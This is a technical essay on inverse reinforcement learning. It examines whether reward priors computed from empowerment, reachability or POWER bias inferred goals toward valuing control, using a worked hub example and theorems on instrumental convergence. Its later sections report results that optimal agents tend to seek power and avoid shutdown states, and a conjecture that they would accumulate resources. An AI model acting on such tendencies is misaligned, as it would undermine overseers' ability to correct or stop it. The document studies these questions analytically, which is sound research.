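# Do reward priors built from controllability favor power-seeking objectives?

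## Inferring a goal from behavior, and why a prior is needed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A learning algorithm (the learner) observes an agent (the demonstrator) and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. The demonstrator presumably tries to accumulate this reward. Engineers use IRL for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as good driving. Researchers who study animal behavior use it to infer what motivates the animals.

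Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so the learner needs another basis for choosing among them. In Bayesian IRL, that basis is the reward prior, the probabilities the learner assigns to reward functions before it sees any behavior. Some methods use a controllability prior, which is computed at least partly from the environment's dynamics, such as which states an agent can reach or how much control a state gives over later ones. Such a prior may lead the learner to infer that the demonstrator values control for its own sake, when the demonstrator only passed through a well-connected state on its way to something else.

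### States, rewards and values

Work on IRL typically models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. (Some papers define reward on a state and an action, or on a whole transition, and the difference matters later.) A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

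The hub example is an MDP with five states. From the start S, an agent can go to a hub H or a closet C. From the hub, one door leads to room A and another to room B. The rooms and the closet are absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The demonstrator always goes to H and then to A. Does it want A, or does it like being in H?

A policy specifies what an agent does in each state, possibly with probabilities. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on, and it satisfies a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

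V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where a is the action that the policy picks in s.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so an optimal agent always picks an action with the highest Q. If γ is 0.9, room A has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, then staying in A forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Going to A and staying there has a value of 9 from the hub and 8.1 from the start.

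### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They found that this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, and proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This rule is a heuristic for selecting one reward function from the many that the evidence supports.

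In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. They drew a four-state MDP in which one observed policy had at least three reasonable explanations, each placing the high reward at a different state. Their method weighs such explanations by Bayes' rule. For a reward function R and observed behavior D,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

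The last factor is the reward prior. The likelihood P(D | R) comes from a demonstrator model, an assumption about how reward turns into behavior. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator usually picks good actions and sometimes errs, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

This is the Boltzmann model. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimality. The model also assumes a fixed policy, so the likelihood of a long record is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of the three standard models, along with exact optimality and the maximum-entropy demonstrator, which gives up some reward to act more randomly.

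Ramachandran and Amir's priors mostly treat each state's reward as an independent draw. They suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have little reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards. For adventure games, they tried a prior based on the Ising model of magnetism, which correlates the rewards of neighboring states.

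An algorithm that infers rewards from behavior can depend on a prior even if it isn't described in Bayesian terms. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that several earlier algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under a uniform or Gaussian prior, each with its own measure of fit to the data. The paper also showed that the way a learner reduces the posterior to one reward function can matter. It used a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. The learner knew the three middle rewards, and its prior for the two ends was centered on the true values. The posterior average still gave a reward function whose optimal policy differed from the demonstrated one in the leftmost state, while the most probable reward function reproduced the demonstrated policy.

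### What behavior leaves open

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note that infinitely many reward functions remain feasible however many demonstrations the learner collects. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classify the causes of this ambiguity, some of which are more harmful than others.

The zero reward is consistent with any behavior, because every policy is optimal under it. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes the optimal policies, whatever the environment. Amin and Singh call both ambiguities representational and regard them as superficial. The Boltzmann model reduces them a little. Under it, an indifferent demonstrator would choose at random, so a long run of consistent choices is strong evidence against the zero reward, and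 the scale of the reward remains ambiguous only if the learner does not know β.

The remaining ambiguity is what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, where two substantively different reward functions produce the same behavior in the environment at hand. In their example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y may also carry a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The observed policy fits both explanations. New mazes distinguish between them. In one, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

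Part of this ambiguity has an exact description. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential shaping. Choose any function Φ on states, the potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the additions cancel in pairs, because the discounted potential the agent gains on entering a state is the amount it loses on the next step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed by the starting state s₀. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

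Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, went on to describe everything that fits a given policy in a given environment. Their demonstrator is the maximum-entropy one, with a weight λ on randomness. For such an agent the logarithm of an action's probability equals (Q − V)/λ, where Q and V include the bonus for randomness. Writing Q as immediate reward plus discounted future value, and solving for the reward f, gives

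f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π is the observed policy and v is any function on states. Each choice of v yields exactly one reward function under which π is optimal and v is the value function. So a learner that knows the policy perfectly still knows nothing about v. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n entries remain free.

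Requiring the reward to depend on the state alone narrows the range of possible rewards, sometimes to a single function up to a constant. Under Cao and colleagues' test for deterministic environments, the learner can recover a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if an agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The hub example fails this test because the hub is linked only to the closet, room A only to room B, and the start to no other state.

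### The hub example in numbers

The missing link between the hub and the rooms is where a liking for control can hide. Take γ = 0.9 again and compare three reward functions:

| | Wants A | Wants A and likes H | Likes only H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub H | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Room A | 1 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | −1/9 | 0 |
| Closet C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q at the start: H minus C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
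| Q at the hub: A minus B | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The demonstrations are evidence against the last column. An agent that cares only about the hub has no reason to prefer either room, so it would pick A ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. The demonstrations can't distinguish between the other two columns. The gaps in Q are identical at both points where the agent has a choice, so a Boltzmann demonstrator behaves the same under both columns, whatever β is. A maximum-entropy demonstrator does too. A million further trips from S to A would multiply both posteriors by the same factor, leaving their ratio the same as in the prior.

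These columns are two points on a line of reward functions that all produce the same behavior. With the start and the closet held at 0 as a reference, the functions on this line give c to the hub, 1 − c/9 to room A and −c/9 to room B, where c can be any number. The line runs in an unidentified direction, which means that no amount of behavior in this environment could reveal a change to the reward function along it. The number c measures how much of the demonstrator's apparent motive the learner attributes to the hub instead of the rooms.

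Potential shaping explains why the trade works. If the potential is 10/9 in both rooms and 0 elsewhere, shaping adds 1 for stepping from the hub into a room and subtracts 1/9 for each further step spent there. The middle column has the same adjustments, except that the 1 is added for being in the hub. The two are indistinguishable in the original environment because every visit to the hub ends with a step into a room.

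Adding a bench to the hub lets an agent stay there. A demonstrator that wants only A still goes on to A, because that is worth 9 and staying forever is worth 0. Under the reward in the middle column, staying is worth 10 and going on is worth 9, so the agent stays and never reaches A. The preferred choice switches at c = 0.9. Watching the demonstrator in the altered environment would show which option it prefers, because it would have to choose between the hub and the rooms, and that choice depends on c. A learner that has only the old demonstrations must rely on its prior.

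Skalse and Abate state the general result that, under each of the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but the reward may not transfer to a new one. Imitating a demonstrator in an unchanging task does not require a reward function at all. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) treats the failure to identify the reward as a safety problem because a machine that acts for a person will face tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

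The error can be large. Amin and Singh simulated agents in grids of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. A learner that saw only one maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. The natural remedy is to vary the environment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing their demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. But a learner often cannot arrange a second environment.

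### Two meanings of "favoring power-seeking"

Power here means control over what happens next. Researchers measure it in several ways, including empowerment (how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future states) and POWER (how well an agent can do from a state, on average over many possible rewards). The hub offers more power than the closet by any ordinary standard.

The claim that a prior favors power-seeking may mean that it favors reward functions whose optimal policies gain control as a means to something else. An agent that wants only room A goes to the hub because the hub leads there, so the hub has instrumental value for it. A learner that infers such a reward has made no mistake about the demonstrator, however much control the resulting policy gains.

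The phrase may also mean that the inferred reward function assigns reward to control itself, so that the hub has terminal value, as with the agent on the bench. Whether controllability priors lead to this is the new question. In the hub example, demonstrations from the original environment cannot determine c. The precise question is whether a learner that computes its prior from the dynamics will estimate c to be higher than the demonstrator's true value.

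## Three ways to measure control

A learner that builds its prior from the dynamics has to reduce them to some number for each state, and the choice of number decides which states the prior favors. Three candidates are empowerment, reachability and POWER. In the hub example they take these values:

| | Start S | Hub H | Room A | Room B | Closet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
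| Other states an agent can reach from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected visits by a random agent, two steps from S | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| POWER, with γ = 0.9 and uniform rewards | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hub beats the closet in every row except the third.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *Empowerment*, as a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, whatever its body or task. They treat an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the received signal. The agent has control to the extent that someone who saw only the signal could tell which actions it took. Mutual information, written I(A; S′), measures this in bits: it is the average reduction in uncertainty about the action once the result is known. Its size depends on how the agent picks its actions, so Klyubin and colleagues take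 the maximum over all ways of picking them, which information theorists call the channel capacity. For n steps from state s,

E_n(s) = max over p(a₁, ..., a_n) of I(a₁, ..., a_n; s_n | s₀ = s).

An agent at the hub that uses the two doors equally often conveys 1 bit, because the room it ends up in shows which door it took. If it used door A nine times in ten, it would convey only 0.47 bits. Empowerment is the most the agent could convey under any way of choosing between the doors, so at the hub it is 1 bit. In the rooms and the closet, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0.

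*Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that when nothing is random, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can be in after n steps. Over two steps, the start scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the hub still scores 1. In Klyubin and colleagues' 100-square maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable squares.

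Random outcomes make the calculation harder. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences, then repeatedly shifts probability toward those whose outcomes differ most from the average. It has to go through every sequence, and there are almost ten million of them with five possible actions at each of ten steps.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this enumeration by training a neural network, the decoder, to guess the actions from the states before and after them. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took, then

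I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | s, s′)].

H(A | s) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. At the hub, with both doors equally likely, H is 1 bit. A decoder that gives 90% to the correct door yields an estimate of 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits, and an untrained one that gives each door 50% yields 0. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little control, or only that the decoder has had little training in that part of the environment.

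To keep the optimization stable, Mohamed and Rezende also limit the uncertainty term, which in effect multiplies H by a weight w. If w is above 1, the estimate is no longer zero when the agent has no control. For example, a closet where all k actions do nothing scores (w − 1) log k. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) uses this estimate, computed one step ahead, as a shaping potential in an IRL method.

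Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate empowerment from skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a policy that can react to what happens, and a classifier tries to identify the skill from the states that follow. They separate potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of policies does exert. The demonstrator in the hub example always picks A, so its effective empowerment at the hub is 0 although its potential empowerment is 1 bit. A learner that estimated empowerment from the demonstrations alone would miss the second door. (Some work on machine assistants, such as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), deliberately uses the effective version for the person being helped.)

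### Reachability, outward and inward

Outward reachability concerns the states an agent can get to. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines REACH(s, a) as the set of states that an agent can reach with positive probability after taking action a in state s. From the start, going to the hub gives {H, A, B} and going to the closet gives {C}. Krakovna and colleagues used a related measure to penalize side effects.

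Turner and colleagues also use visit distributions, because a set of reachable states doesn't show when or how often the agent is in each state. A visit distribution records the discounted number of visits to every state under a given policy. An agent in the closet has one possible visit distribution, an agent at the hub has two, and an agent at the start has three.

Inward reachability is how easily an agent gets to the state itself. One way to measure it is to let an agent act at random from the start and count its expected visits to each state. After one step, the agent is at the hub or in the closet, with probability 0.5 each. After two steps, it is in room A or room B with probability 0.25 each, and in the closet with probability 0.5. Over the two steps, the expected number of visits is 0.5 for the hub, 0.25 for each room and 1 for the closet.

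The closet ranks first because an agent that enters it stays there, and each further step counts as another visit. Over ten steps, the closet gets 5 visits, each room gets 2.25, and the hub still gets 0.5. If we measured the chance of ever arriving instead, the hub and the closet would tie at 0.5.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take a distribution over reward functions, find the optimal value of a state under each one, and average:

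POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V* is the value of the state under an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in its current state. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. An agent at the hub goes to the better room and collects its reward forever, so V*(H) − R(H) = (γ/(1 − γ)) · max(R(A), R(B)). The factor γ/(1 − γ) cancels, so the hub's score is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. An agent in the closet collects the closet's reward forever, so the closet's score is 1/2, the average of a single draw. Neither score depends on γ. The start's score is 0.73 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, as γ approaches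 1.

These POWER values depend on the reward distribution. If the distribution always gives the closet a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, the closet's POWER is 1 and the hub's is 0. (This is why Turner and colleagues' theorems about power-seeking concern most relabelings of a distribution and not every distribution.) A reward prior built from POWER therefore needs another reward prior, whereas empowerment and reachability need only the dynamics and a choice of what counts as a separate state.

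### When the measures agree

Suppose every door in the hub example worked in both directions and an agent always had to move. The hub would have three neighbors, the start two, and the rooms and the closet one each. The measures would then largely agree, because a random walk on such a map visits each state in proportion to its number of neighbors.

Suppose the chance of finding the walker at a state with d neighbors is kd, for some constant k. The walker is equally likely to move to each of the d neighbors, so the state passes k to each. It also receives k from each neighbor, or kd in total, so the chances stay the same after each step. Here the neighbor counts add up to 8, so k is 1/8, and in the long run the walker spends 3/8 of its time at the hub, 1/4 at the start and 1/8 at each of the other three states.

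One-step empowerment is log₂ d, which gives the same order, with 1.58 bits at the hub, 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere. POWER also gives that order when γ is near 0, meaning the agent cares almost only about the next step. It is then the average of the largest of d draws, d/(d + 1), which is 3/4 at the hub, 2/3 at the start and 1/2 elsewhere.

Researchers have found similar agreement in larger environments. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, squares with higher empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all other squares. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of this link. Empowerment is the average logarithm of a ratio: the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a future state if it draws a skill at random each time, divided by the number it needs if it commits to one skill. At the hub, an agent that picks doors at random needs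 two attempts on average to reach room A and a committed agent needs one, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

One-way doors and absorbing states break the agreement. The number of ways into a state then need not be related to the number of ways out, so a dead end can have many entrances. In the original hub example, the most visited state is the closet, which has no exits.

Over a long time horizon, states with different numbers of neighbors can have nearly the same POWER, even when all doors work both ways. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step with certainty from either of two states to the other, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, however many doors each state has. In the original example, the hub's POWER exceeds the closet's by 1/6 at every γ, because the agent can't leave the closet.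 So for a patient agent, differences in POWER mostly reflect options that the agent can't regain once it loses them.

### Hard cases

**Redundant actions.** Klyubin and colleagues count actions that have the same effect only once, so extra doors from the hub to room A leave the hub's empowerment at 1 bit. The extra doors don't change outward reachability or POWER either, but they do change inward reachability. If nine of the hub's ten doors lead to A, a random agent starting at S ends up in A with probability 0.45 and in B with probability 0.05.

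Turner and colleagues use an extreme example to show a weakness of POWER. Their agent has 10^(10^10) actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one terminal state, one leads to another, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards, the second state has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the second state is effectively worth 1/2. They propose a variant of POWER that averages over the policies an agent would actually produce instead of the optimal ones.

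**Outcomes the agent can't steer.** The next table compares four situations, each one step away from absorbing outcomes. POWER again assumes independent uniform rewards.

| Situation | Outcomes within reach | Empowerment, in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice of two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One coin toss between two outcomes, no choice | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A choice of two coin tosses, four outcomes in all | 4 | 1 | 0.62 |
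| A choice of three targets, hit 80% of the time (10% for each of the others) | 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

No two columns give the same ranking. Outward reachability gives full credit for outcomes that happen by luck. Empowerment gives full credit for choosing between two coin tosses, because each of the four possible outcomes reveals which toss the agent chose. But the agent can't guarantee any of those outcomes.

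In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) treat a choice between two coin tosses as giving less power than a choice between two certain outcomes. They take the probability with which a person can attain each possible goal, raise it to the power ζ, add up the results, and take the logarithm. With ζ = 1, both choices score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the choice between coin tosses scores 0, while the choice between certain outcomes still scores 1. They also prove that empowerment can't exceed their measure for a fully rational agent facing a single choice, when each outcome is a goal and ζ = 1.

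Ji, Levine and colleagues use a case like the last row to show that empowerment and average attainable reward can rank states differently. Their agent hits its chosen target, one of three, with probability 23/30, which gives an empowerment of 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for two certain outcomes. Yet the three noisy targets offer more reward on average, partly because the variance of the reward distribution grows with the number of targets, so that splitting one state into two doesn't alter the returns. With uniform rewards, POWER is almost the same in both cases, at 0.663 for the noisy targets and 0.667 for the certain outcomes. They also prove that in a finite environment, with independent normal rewards scaled in this way, an agent that picks its best skill earns on average at least about half its empowerment (in natural units, where a bit is 0.69).

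**A longer horizon.** Looking further ahead can erase differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent planning 100 steps ahead in the 100-square maze could reach every square from every other, so all of them would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If an agent has to keep moving, the ranking may keep changing as the horizon grows. In the two-way version of the hub example, an agent from the hub can be in three places after an odd number of steps and two after an even number. These counts are reversed for an agent from the start, so the higher-ranked state alternates with each added step.

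Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly for this reason, and also because it ignores which states the agent passes through. Ji, Levine and colleagues avoid the alternation by using a random stopping time set by the discount factor γ, and on their definition the hub scores 0.9 bits at γ = 0.9. The choice of γ still matters a good deal. In one of their grids with an inner wall, empowerment peaked in the middle of each side at γ = 0.5 and at the doorway at γ = 0.95.

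**Control over trivial things.** Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal living in total darkness would gain empowerment from being able to produce a flash it can see, even if the flash is useless. Similarly, if the closet had a panel of four light switches that the agent could set in one step, it would have 16 distinguishable conditions and 4 bits of empowerment, four times the hub's. POWER with independent uniform rewards has the same problem. It rises to 16/17 because each pattern of lights gets its own reward, drawn from the same distribution as a room's. If all 16 patterns always carry the same reward, the closet's POWER returns to 1/2.

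In continuous environments the problem has no upper limit. Ji, Levine and colleagues construct cases where an agent can choose among any number of outcomes that are very close together. The agent's empowerment can be made arbitrarily large, but its choice makes almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly across outcomes.

The usual remedy is to restrict what counts as an outcome. In the survival game Crafter, Ji, Lin and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from skills such as lowering its own health. This worked well enough that the agents built shelters at night, but the choice reflected the designers' view of what matters in the game, so a prior that uses such a measure depends on human judgment as well as the environment's dynamics.

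**Another agent's options.** Suppose a second agent is in a two-exit room off the hub, and the demonstrator can bolt that room shut on its way to A or B. The demonstrator now has four possible outcomes, because it can reach either destination with the room bolted or unbolted. Its empowerment at the hub rises from 1 bit to 2, and its POWER from 2/3 to 4/5. If it bolts the room, the second agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0, but neither of the demonstrator's measures reflects that loss.

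Salge and colleagues describe some settings where one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, and others where agents that each pursue their own empowerment end up with plenty. Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking POWER disempowers others. The second agent also affects the demonstrator's control, because its habits are part of the demonstrator's environment. Heitzig and Potham therefore compute a person's power from explicit assumptions about how everyone else will act.

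### Several priors under one name

A prior "built from controllability" could be any of several priors, and these can rank states differently. A prior that places higher expected reward on states with high one-step empowerment favors the hub over the rooms and the closet. One that places it on states where a random agent spends more time favors the closet, and over four or more steps it ranks the hub last. A prior based on POWER can give either ranking, depending on the initial reward distribution.

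## How much power-seeking a neutral prior already produces

An agent with no interest in control may still go to the hub, because two of the three final states are reached through it. A prior that treats every state alike therefore predicts that most demonstrators will choose the hub over the closet. Any bias from a controllability prior adds to this baseline.

To find the baseline, suppose again that each state's reward is an independent uniform draw from [0, 1] and that the agent acts optimally. After rescaling, going to the hub beats going to the closet when

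(1 − γ)R(H) + γ max(R(A), R(B)) > R(C).

The left side is between 0 and 1, so a uniform draw falls below it with probability equal to its value. Averaging over the rewards gives (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/6. Going to the hub is therefore optimal with probability 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 2/3 in the limit as γ approaches 1. The limit is the same for any continuous distribution, because each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

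Nearly all of this tendency is instrumental, and the hub's own reward contributes little. It has a weight of only 1 − γ in the comparison, and at γ = 0.9 the reward functions that favor the hub give it an average reward of 0.51, compared with 0.5 across all reward functions.

The hub example is a small case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the best-known statement of the thesis, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines two claims: that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the hub example the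 two claims coincide because the reward function includes everything the agent cares about. When a reward function covers only some of an agent's concerns, the first claim can be true without the second.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent with randomly selected desires to do. He finds three tendencies: toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that offer more choices later. The hub is an example of the third. He finds no such tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

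### Relabelings and the meaning of "most"

Independent, identically distributed rewards are a strong assumption, and Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold for any prior. They got them by comparing each prior with its relabelings. A relabeling permutes the states, so that one state's reward moves to another. The orbit of a reward function or a prior is the set of all its relabelings.

If the five states of the hub example have five different rewards, the orbit has 120 members. For γ close enough to 1, only the rewards of the two rooms and the closet matter. The closet has the highest of those three rewards in 40 members, and one of the rooms has it in the other 80, so two-thirds of the orbit favors the hub. These counts are the same for any five different rewards.

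Turner and colleagues turn this kind of count into a definition. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the prior D, such as the probabilities that two different actions are optimal. Then f is at least as large as g for most priors if, for every D,

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) > g(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) < g(D′)}.

Tied members don't count for either side. The inequality must hold in every orbit, so it applies whatever the starting prior, even one that puts all its probability on a single known reward function. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabeling doesn't change the prior, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality holds for that prior itself.

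### The two theorems

Turner and colleagues' first main result applies at every discount factor. It compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one that is available after a. Then the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, and two conclusions follow under further conditions:

- Action a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most priors, provided the agent can't return to its current state after taking a′.
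- Action a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most priors, provided the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now.

If *a* also offers an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse statements fail, so the advantage is real.

The hub example doesn't meet the copying condition when γ is below 1. An agent reaches its final state in one step if it picks the closet but in two if it picks the hub, and no swap of states removes this delay. The rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and −10 can be assigned to the five states in 20 ways. With γ = 0.9, the closet is the better choice in 9 of them and the hub in 7, with 4 ties. One reason is that an agent must pass through the hub to reach a room, so a reward of −10 there is enough to make the closet better.

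Adding a hallway in front of the closet would restore the symmetry. Swapping the hallway with the hub and the closet with room A turns the route to the closet into the route to room A and leaves room B as an extra option. The theorem would then apply at every γ.

The second main result concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average depends only on an agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then, for most priors, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. In the hub example, the larger set is staying in room A and staying in room B, and the smaller set is staying in the closet, so the theorem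 applies without a hallway.

As a corollary, if an agent could stay forever in any of three or more states, average-reward agents tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which designers often model as a state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score, most reward functions over states make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, because a surviving player could still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with γ near 1 would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

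These results don't make power-seeking optimal by definition. Knowing where agents tend to end up doesn't tell us how they get there. For example, a robot that rarely stays in the center of a room forever may still pass through it. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment where seeking POWER is usually a detour. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, but under uniform rewards north is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a minority of them can raise it substantially.

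### Where a controllability prior sits in its orbit

The theorems give every relabeling of a prior equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabelings may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. For a controllability prior, we know which relabeling we have because the method computes it from the dynamics.

Suppose a prior adds 1 to the reward of one state and is otherwise uniform, as before. Moving the bonus from state to state produces an orbit of five priors. At γ = 0.9 they give the following probabilities that going to the hub is optimal:

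| State with the bonus | Probability that the hub is optimal |
|---|---|
| None (the neutral prior) | 0.65 |
| Start S | 0.65 |
| Hub H | 0.75 |
| Room A | 0.998 |
| Room B | 0.998 |
| Closet C | 0 |

Four of the five priors favor going to the hub, but we can't predict what a particular method will do from this count. A prior based on one-step empowerment corresponds to the hub row, since its bonus for the start doesn't affect the choice. A prior based on a random agent's visits is closest to the closet row, under which no optimal agent goes to the hub.

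The table also shows that the frequency of power-seeking is a poor measure of the bias at issue. The priors that most strongly favor going to the hub add reward to a room, and under them the demonstrator has no special liking for the hub. Adding one unit of reward to the hub itself, equal to the full range of the original rewards, raises the probability of going there only from 0.65 to 0.75. At γ = 0.99 the increase is about 0.01. A prior can therefore assign a much larger terminal reward to control and still give almost the same prediction about the first step as a neutral prior.

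Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, helps show which results depend on neutrality. He replaces the MDP with a decision tree and gives the agent a utility for each final outcome, to avoid assuming that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards. His "randomly generated" agent has a utility function drawn from a distribution that is symmetric (swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the function's probability), excludes no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. A prior that favors particular outcomes because of the dynamics violates the symmetry condition.

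Tarsney defines power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and compares two positions in three ways:

| More power means | How a random agent chooses | Needs a symmetric prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Having all the same lotteries and at least one more | More likely to pick the more powerful position | No |
| Being able to improve on every lottery in every direction | Almost certain to pick it | No |
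| Having all the same lotteries and more, after relabeling the outcomes | At least as likely to pick it | Yes |

The last column follows from Tarsney's proofs. Whatever an agent wants, if it has strictly more lotteries it can still do what it would have done with fewer, so no prior over outcomes can make the extra lotteries harmful. However, only the third comparison ranks the hub above the closet, because the closet isn't one of the hub's options until we swap it with a room. The baseline of 2/3 therefore depends on the symmetry between the closet and the rooms, which a prior favoring particular final states would break.

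A door from the hub to the closet would change this. The agent could then reach every final state from the hub, so if it cared only about where it ended up, it would lose nothing by going to the hub. Tarsney reaches the related conclusion that we can't rank many pairs of options by power until we know something about the agent's goals, but that we can predict more from instrumental convergence when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

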